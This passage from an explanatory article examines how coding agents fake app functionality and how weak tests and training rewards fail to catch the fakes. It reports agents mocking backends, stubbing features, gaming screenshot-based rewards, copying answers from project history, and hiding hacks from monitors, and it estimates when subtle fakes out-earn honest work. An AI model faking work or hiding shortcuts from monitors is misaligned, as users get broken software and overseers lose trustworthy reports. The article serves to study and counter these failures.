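The login button is a fake, but clicking it does nothing, so the tester can see the fault. The other two planted defects also show on the page. None of the three resembles a convincing fake, such as a login that accepts any password or a to-do list that loses everything on reload. Because the tester judges each app by the content of the page, it could catch all the planted defects and still miss every convincing fake. Adding a third copy of each app, with faked functionality, would directly test whether the tester can catch convincing fakes.

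The system's own tests have gaps in the same area. In a separate check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote tests for all 101 WebGen-Bench requests, and these covered 88.9% of the human-written tests. The missing tests included checks that an update persists and that a notification arrives, which are among the most likely to expose a fake.

Results from Liang and colleagues suggest that wrongly failing a working app can do harm, although they describe it as safe because it only causes an unnecessary repair. When Qwen3.5 was the tester, it often failed to operate a page and marked the app as faulty. The unnecessary repairs that followed used up the available rounds and broke features that worked. With Qwen3.5, 56.2% of test runs ended in failure and the builder abandoned 48.8% of the features, compared with 21.3% and 12.1% when Claude Sonnet was the tester.

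### A test that doesn't need the server

Agents also write tests that stay with the app. Such a test can hide a missing backend if it contains a mock:

```js
test('a visitor can book a slot', async ({ page }) => {
  await page.route('**/api/bookings', (route) =>
    route.fulfill({ status: 201, json: { status: 'confirmed' } })
  );
  await page.goto('http://localhost:4173/');
  // choose a slot, fill in the form and submit it, as before
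  await expect(page.getByText('Booking confirmed')).toBeVisible();
});
```

The `page.route` call intercepts the booking request and returns a success code, so the request never reaches the server. The browser code, which isn't faked, then displays "Booking confirmed". The test would pass even if the server had no booking code.

This is a reasonable test of the form, but it isn't enough if nothing else tests the rest of the app. The agent might also write a server test that replaces the database with a mock, and that test would pass even if the bookings table didn't exist. In that case, both tests would pass even though the barber's app couldn't take a booking.

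*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, published in February 2026, shows how often agents add mocks, but not how often those mocks hide a problem. Hora and Robbes searched the test code in commits for new names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". They didn't check whether the real component existed or whether another test covered it.

The main result is also easy to misread, because the abstract presents percentages of the commits that changed tests as percentages of all commits. About 8% of all commits by agents added mocks to tests, compared with 3% of all commits by other authors. Part of that difference is because agents change tests more often, in 23% of their commits compared with 13% for other authors.

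Within individual projects, the difference was clear only where agents had made at least 50 commits. The rates there were 36% for agents and 28% for others, which the researchers call a small effect. In projects with 10 to 49 agent commits, the rates were 27% and 24%, a negligible effect. These differences are too small to justify treating agents' tests as a different kind of evidence from other tests.

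### Tests in vibe-coded projects

Many vibe-coded apps have no tests at all. *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (Hora, Montandon and Petrillo, 2026) examined 335 GitHub projects whose creators described them as vibe-coded, and found test files in 52.8%. The rate was 57.0% in a control group of similar age, size and popularity, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. It was around 90% in popular projects, but those are a poor comparison because they are usually much larger and have more contributors.

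Tests are becoming more common. They appeared in 18.2% of projects from February and March 2025 and in 72.2% of those from October and November 2026. Each two-month group averages only about 30 projects, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the rise is large. Hora and colleagues suggest that agents may increasingly write tests without being asked.

Nearly half of the projects with tests already had them in the first commit, so the agent that wrote the app may have written its tests in the same session, with the same misunderstandings. The researchers looked for test files by name and location and didn't assess what the tests checked, so the mocked booking test would count as a test. Only 40.0% of projects written mainly in JavaScript or TypeScript, the usual languages for web apps, had tests.

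The study is probably weak evidence about the barber, because it covered public GitHub projects with at least five stars, a sign of interest from other users. It wouldn't include a private booking app that someone had Replit build.

### Do rules against mock data work?

A user can put a rule such as "never use mock data" in a project's instruction file, which many coding agents read at the start of each session. This rule is easy to add, but there is little evidence of how well it works.

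*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules in such files with what agents then committed. Across the 2,053 rules that could be checked, the average compliance rate per rule was 59.8%. For rules about testing, it was 49.2%. Agents followed 54.4% of the rules every time and never followed 37.3%.

The study has no separate figure for rules about mocks, and its measurements are rough. The checks were programs generated by a language model, and only 67 of the 94 that one of the researchers reviewed implemented the rule correctly. Half of the rules had three or fewer relevant commits. The study also doesn't show what the agents would have done without a rule, so it doesn't measure a rule's effect.

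Individual projects offer only weak evidence that rules about mocks affect what agents do. The browser-use project bans mocks of anything except language models. Hora and Robbes found five agent commits there that added mocks, and two seemed to break the rule. Home Assistant asks for mocks of outside services, and 61 of its 87 agent test commits added mocks. Both results are consistent with the rules working, but a home-automation project has many outside devices and services to mock anyway.

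In FullStack-Bench, agents faked many server functions despite a rule against mock data. FullStack-Bench didn't test agents without the rule, though, so the rule may still have prevented other fakes. Matter compared agents with and without a rule, and found that a specific ban on replacement packages worked well in some set-ups and badly in others.

An agent may also become less likely to follow rules during a long job, such as building a whole app, which requires many functions. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a study by McMillan of 1,650 Claude Code sessions, in which compliance became less likely as the agent wrote more functions, though this result was exploratory.

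A rule can't give an agent an ability it lacks, either. In a small experiment, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) reran two tasks that agents had narrowly failed. Adding the project's real instruction file never turned a failure into a success.

Turning a rule into an automatic check seems more effective. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* also cites ContextCov, a tool that converts written rules into checks that run outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with these checks and 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt. For the booking app, the rule "never use mock data" could become a script that makes a booking under a random name and fails unless the name reaches the database. The script would also avoid an ambiguity in the rule, which could be read as banning the invented customer a tester has to enter to test the form.

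### What a separate tester adds

For ordinary faults, a tester's capability seems to matter more than whether it is a different model from the builder. When Qwen3.5 tested its own apps, scores rose a little in one arrangement and fell slightly in the other two. When Claude Sonnet tested them instead, scores rose above the baseline in all three. Claude Sonnet's independence from the builder may explain the improvement, but so may its greater capability. It also gained up to 23.7 points when it tested its own apps.

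A different tester is useful when it makes different mistakes. Suppose that the builder overlooks 30% of visible faults when it tests its own app, and that a second tester also overlooks 30%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% get past both:

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

If both testers always overlook the same faults, the second adds nothing, and 30% get through. A fresh context should make their mistakes less similar, since the tester hasn't just written the code. But two copies of the same model may still both assume that a confirmation message proves a booking was made. None of these studies measured how similar the mistakes are.

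Even a fully independent tester won't expose a convincing fake if it sees only the page. The tester needs access to something the fake doesn't control, such as the database or the mail server's inbox. It also needs a test plan from someone other than the builder, because a builder that forgot about emails won't plan a test for them.

The disadvantage of a fresh context is that the new tester has to discover that the emails are fake, information the builder already had when it wrote `sendConfirmation` as a stub. Agents don't reliably disclose such information unprompted, but asking for it takes little effort. The barber could ask the builder to list everything in the app that isn't real yet, and have a separate tester check the features that aren't on the list.

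## What happens when a check that can be fooled trains the agent?

Companies also use automated checks to train the models behind coding agents. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a check gives each attempt a score called a reward, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. If faked functionality passes the check, the model can learn to produce it.

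### When faking pays better than building

Suppose an agent can either try to build a real booking backend or fake one. A real attempt works and passes the check 40% of the time, while a fake passes 90% of the time. At first, the agent fakes 20 out of every 100 booking features:

80 real attempts × 0.40 = 32 passes

20 fakes × 0.90 = 18 passes

Fakes are 20% of the attempts but 36% of the passes. If training makes the agent imitate its passes, it will fake about 36% of the features in the next round. Each round multiplies the odds of a fake by 0.90 / 0.40 = 2.25:

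| Rounds of training | Share of features faked | Features that pass | Features that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 32% |
| 1 | 36% | 58% | 26% |
| 2 | 56% | 68% | 18% |
| 3 | 74% | 77% | 10% |

Anyone who watched only the pass rate would think the agent was improving. (The example leaves out that training also makes the agent better at real backends, which would slow the decline or even reverse it.)

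If a stricter check lets only 10% of fakes through, the odds of a fake fall to a quarter of their previous value each round, and the share of faked features drops from 20% to about 6% after one round. Faking becomes less common only if the check passes fewer than 40% of fakes, because honest work succeeds 40% of the time. A check that catches half of the fakes would therefore still make them more common.

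That point is lower for harder features. If only 5% of honest attempts at card payments work, fakes still have the advantage under the stricter check, because 10% of them pass it.

False alarms also affect whether honest attempts pass more often than fakes. If the stricter check wrongly rejects a quarter of the working backends, honest attempts pass 30% of the time, still more often than fakes. If it rejects 80% of them, honest attempts pass only 8% of the time, and fakes again pass more often. If the check always fails a server that keeps a copy of the opening hours in memory, the agent will also learn to avoid that design, even though it is a good one.

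### A reward that broke the games

The most direct evidence comes from *CogEvol* (2026), a report on models that generate slides and interactive web pages for teaching. Originally, models that judged screenshots provided the reward for web pages. The developers wanted better games, so they made games a third of the training batch for their smaller model. Its game scores fell by 12.1 points, while its scores on the other page types they had emphasized improved. The games had attractive opening screens but didn't respond properly to the player.

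The developers then changed the reward by adding a program that operates each page's controls in a browser and a rule that fails pages with serious faults. They retrained from the same starting model, with the same data and schedule, and game scores rose by 5.8 points. Since only the reward had changed, the original reward very likely caused the broken games.

The larger model showed the same problem. These scores all use the newer reward, on a scale of 0 to 100:

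| Version of the larger model | Games | All web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning on web pages | 54.6 | 60.5 |
| Trained with the screenshot reward | 18.8 | 59.6 |
| Trained with the newer reward | 57.6 | 63.7 |

The average score reflected little of the damage because only 60 of the 500 test pages were games. The old judge also understated the damage, with the game score falling 9.7 points, compared with about 36 under the newer reward.

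The newer reward is also used to compute the benchmark scores, which gives the model trained on it an advantage. Human testers, a more independent check, found 25% of pages unusable before the fix and 10% afterward, though apparently in samples of only 24 and 30 pages.

The model had learned to produce the part of the page that the judge could see and neglect the rest, although a broken game on a page with no server differs from a booking that never reaches a database. The model writes each page in a single pass, without testing it against the judge, so it could learn what the check didn't cover without seeing the check.

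The slides are a clearer case of faking. The model began imitating charts with styled text, which let it avoid the rules for real charts. The developers added a penalty for this. The rules went through five versions, each closing a loophole the model had just learned to use.

*CogEvol* also shows that false alarms can discard good training data. One check of possible training examples recognized a page's controls only if they had slider-style names, so it rejected working simulations with drop-down menus or checkboxes. Fixing the check recovered 4,412 pages, a fifth of the final collection.

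### Rewards for building websites

The team behind FullStack-Bench had earlier trained small models with rewards based on what appears in the browser. Lu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *WebGen-Agent*, used two scores. A vision model graded a screenshot of the site's landing page from 0 to 5. If the page looked good enough, a browser agent tried the site's functions, and a model graded the record of that test from 1 to 5. The reward was the sum:

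reward = screenshot score + browser-test score

A beautiful site where half the functions work therefore scores 5 + 3 = 8, the same as an average-looking site where everything works.

Training a 7-billion-parameter model with this reward, which combines a screenshot score and a browser score, raised its accuracy on WebGen-Bench's interface tests from 38.9% to 45.4%. Training with only the screenshot score gave 40.2%, and with only the browser score 40.4%. But neither score depends on whether the application saves a database record or sends an email, so a fake booking form could get the maximum score.

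Human reviewers judged 89% to 93% of the browser grades accurate, but they saw the same browser records as the grader, and the benchmark tested only the interface. The improvement could therefore include more convincing fakes as well as more working features, and these results can't separate the two. WebGen-Agent lost many backend passes on FullStack-Bench, but that test used a much larger model without this training, so it doesn't show that the reward caused the fakes.

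Other rewards target more obvious failures, such as pages that don't render. In *ReLook* (2025), a model judges a page from its code and from screenshots taken at several moments, and the reward is zero if any required screenshot fails. This rule doesn't catch a fake booking form that renders correctly, although the judge might notice the fake in the code.

Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WebCoder*, go further. A separate program builds, runs and inspects the finished project, and it ignores whatever the agent wrote about its own work. The reward is:

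R = G × Q

G is 1 if the project builds, starts and renders, and 0 otherwise. Q is the weighted share of a checklist that the project satisfies. An agent can't earn anything by writing "All bookings are saved", but a fake loses only the weight of the checks that expose it. If 10% of the weight depends on real storage, a fake that satisfies the rest of the checklist still scores 0.9.

The trained model satisfied 72.8% of the requirements on a new benchmark, up from 64.8% before training. The agent can't see the benchmark's 1,125 checklist items, so the gain probably reflects more than fitting to known tests. But the projects are front ends, so the results don't show how the same training would affect the server code it writes.

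Dou and colleagues also estimate progress during a long job by measuring how much of the expected content appears on the page the agent last opened. Placeholder text could raise that estimate, but the damage should be limited because the estimate only moves credit between stages of the job, while the final inspection determines the average credit.

### What Qwen's developers found

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models, compares rewards for several kinds of coding work. For web pages, the team tried judges that use static screenshots and source code. During training, the model learned to write increasingly long styling and browser code, which raised its scores without a matching improvement in the pages.

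Training with a judge that also used the page gave higher test scores and kept the length of the code stable. In this judge, one model plans a list of clicks and other actions, a program carries them out in a browser, and another model grades the recorded behavior and the code against a checklist.

The team also had a model write four versions of each page and fine-tuned it on the ones this judge preferred. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. Some of that gain may have come from the extra training rather than the judge's choices, since the comparison is with the model before fine-tuning.

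The fixed-screenshot judges ranked eight models much as people did, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. But they agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons between pages. Ties may account for some of the disagreement. Reinforcement learning depends on comparing individual attempts, so a judge that is good enough for a leaderboard can still reward the wrong attempts in training.

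Whole projects were harder to grade. The team had an AI evaluator inspect complete code projects and compared its scores with the results of the original projects' tests. The evaluator often read code without running it, and it sometimes repaired bugs before grading or explained away failed tests. With better instructions, it picked the best of up to four candidates 67.4% of the time, up from 57.9%, but adding more rules lowered the rate to 59.6%.

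Even the best evaluator, Claude Opus 4.7, scored projects too high. A score of 8 or more was meant to indicate a pass, but the projects that received one passed an average of only 61.5% of the original tests. Some of those tests may have required details that the request didn't specify, but many of the accepted projects must have had serious faults.

A flawed evaluator can still be useful. Fine-tuning on 9,139 examples that an evaluator had approved gave a final benchmark score of 23.5, compared with 21.6 for the same number of randomly chosen examples. Fine-tuning on all 19,050 examples without the evaluator scored slightly higher, at 24.8.

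The team also trained models on software engineers' reactions to a coding assistant. They counted it as implicit approval when a user accepted the result and immediately asked for something new. The barber's "Great, now add some photos" would therefore count in favor of a booking page that keeps everything in local storage.

### Learning fakes by imitation

A model can also learn to fake functionality without any reward, because supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate examples, including their faults. *FullStack-Agent* compares two sets of 2,000 examples, where each example is a record of an agent building a website.

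For one set, an agent built websites directly from written requests. The other set started from real projects on GitHub. An agent read each project and wrote a request that could have led to it. Another agent then recreated the project in an empty template, and a program removed all traces of the original from the record, so the record looks as if someone built the site from scratch.

The researchers fine-tuned the same 30-billion-parameter model on each set and ran the backend tests with and without the database log check:

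| Training examples | Accuracy without log check | Accuracy with log check | Passes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 38.7 | 15% |
| Built directly from requests | 50.7 | 33.6 | 34% |
| Rebuilt from real projects | 55.6 | 45.4 | 18% |

After training on the directly built examples, the model seemed to improve by 5.2 points, but its accuracy fell by 5.1 points when the test required database activity. The number of tests that passed without adequate database activity rose from about 41 to about 103 out of 604. Training on the rebuilt examples improved both scores, but the number of these passes still rose to about 62.

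The likely explanation is that the directly built websites contained fakes and the model copied them, while real projects more often used their databases. The researchers don't make this claim and instead attribute the difference to the quality of the real projects. Other explanations are possible, such as the model learning to write more server code but not to connect it to a database. Counting the fakes in the 2,000 directly built examples would help settle the question.

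This experiment shows that training can raise the score on one check while lowering it on a stricter one. It didn't use a reward, so it can't show that a reward encourages faking. The result still matters for reinforcement learning because developers often fine-tune a model on examples first. If those examples contain faked functionality, the model starts with a habit of faking that a weak reward can then strengthen.

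### Tests that the reward doesn't use

A simple precaution is to remove shortcuts before training starts. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that were asked to write or repair code and instead found the answer in the project's history or copied it from another folder. The developers deleted those copies. They also isolated the test files and restored the originals before scoring, so the agent's changes to the tests couldn't affect the result.

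Held-out tests stop an agent from writing code fitted to particular answers, like the lookup-table compiler in SpecBench. They are less effective if their results are used as the reward. The agent still can't read the tests, but over thousands of attempts it can learn which kinds of work they never check.

Developers therefore need some checks that never influence training, preferably based on different evidence. For the booking app, a browser agent could supply the reward while the developers separately count the bookings that reach the database. If browser passes rise but stored bookings don't, the training is probably teaching the agent to fake functionality. The *FullStack-Agent* comparison shows the same pattern.

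Developers can also include database and email records in the reward, but the effect depends on how they combine the scores. If they add them, as Lu and colleagues did with theirs, a good-looking page can make up for a missing booking. They can prevent this by giving no reward for a booking unless it also reaches the database. The newer reward in *CogEvol* uses both methods, with a weighted score for most qualities and outright failure for serious faults.

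### Penalties and concealment

Developers can also penalize shortcuts that they detect. *The Verification Horizon* tested this on repairs to existing software. A monitor examined the agent's commands, edits and network connections for signs of cheating, such as downloading the official fix, and training penalized the runs it flagged. These are averages over three benchmarks:

| Result | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
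|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model trained without the monitor had an ordinary pass rate almost 8 points higher, but far more of its passes came from shortcuts.

The same monitor set the penalties and counted the remaining shortcuts, so an agent that learned to hide its shortcuts would appear to have stopped taking them. In the worst case, hidden shortcuts could account for the whole 20-point rise in unflagged passes. That seems unlikely, because a download leaves a record whatever the agent writes about it. The team also had an AI reviewer look for new tricks after each stage of training and added them to the monitor's list. But the agent would still earn a full reward for any trick that both the reviewer and the monitor missed.

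The worry about concealment has some experimental support. *The Verification Horizon* cites a 2025 paper in which Baker and colleagues found that heavily penalizing a model for reasoning about a hack could teach it to leave the hack out of its written reasoning and carry it out anyway. This is a good reason to base penalties on what the agent did rather than what it wrote.

A small calculation shows how a penalty can favor better fakes. Say that a pass earns 1 and a detected fake earns −1. The check catches 90% of crude fakes and 20% of subtle ones, and honest attempts still work 40% of the time:

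crude fake: 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8

subtle fake: 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6

honest attempt: 0.4

The agent learns to avoid crude fakes, but subtle ones still earn more reward than honest work. Raising the penalty to 5 lowers the average reward for a subtle fake to 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, which is less than honest work earns. But if the check also wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, their average reward falls to 0.36 − 0.5 = −0.14, and the agent would do best to build nothing. Severe penalties are therefore safe only if false alarms are rare, and they have no effect on a fake that the check never catches.

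### Credit for admitting that a feature is unfinished

An ordinary reward gives an agent nothing for saying that it couldn't build card payments, so even a small chance of passing makes a fake worthwhile. Developers could give partial credit for an accurate report of failure. In the payment example, honest attempts work 5% of the time and 10% of fakes pass. If an honest report of failure earns 0.2, honest work becomes the better choice:

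honest attempt: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24

fake: 0.10

The evidence for this remedy is mostly indirect. Giving agents a clear way to report a problem, along with a specific rule, reduced faking in several of the earlier experiments, but those experiments changed only the instructions. In *The Verification Horizon*, an AI judge scored the agent's communication on tasks it failed to solve, and the score was 26.5% higher after training on users' reactions than after ordinary fine-tuning. The score covers how clearly the agent explained problems, but the training didn't specifically reward admitting failure.

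Partial credit could also encourage the agent to give up. In the payment example, an agent that reports failure without trying earns 0.20, only slightly less than one that makes an honest attempt. Developers would have to keep the credit small, or give it only when the agent's record shows a serious attempt.
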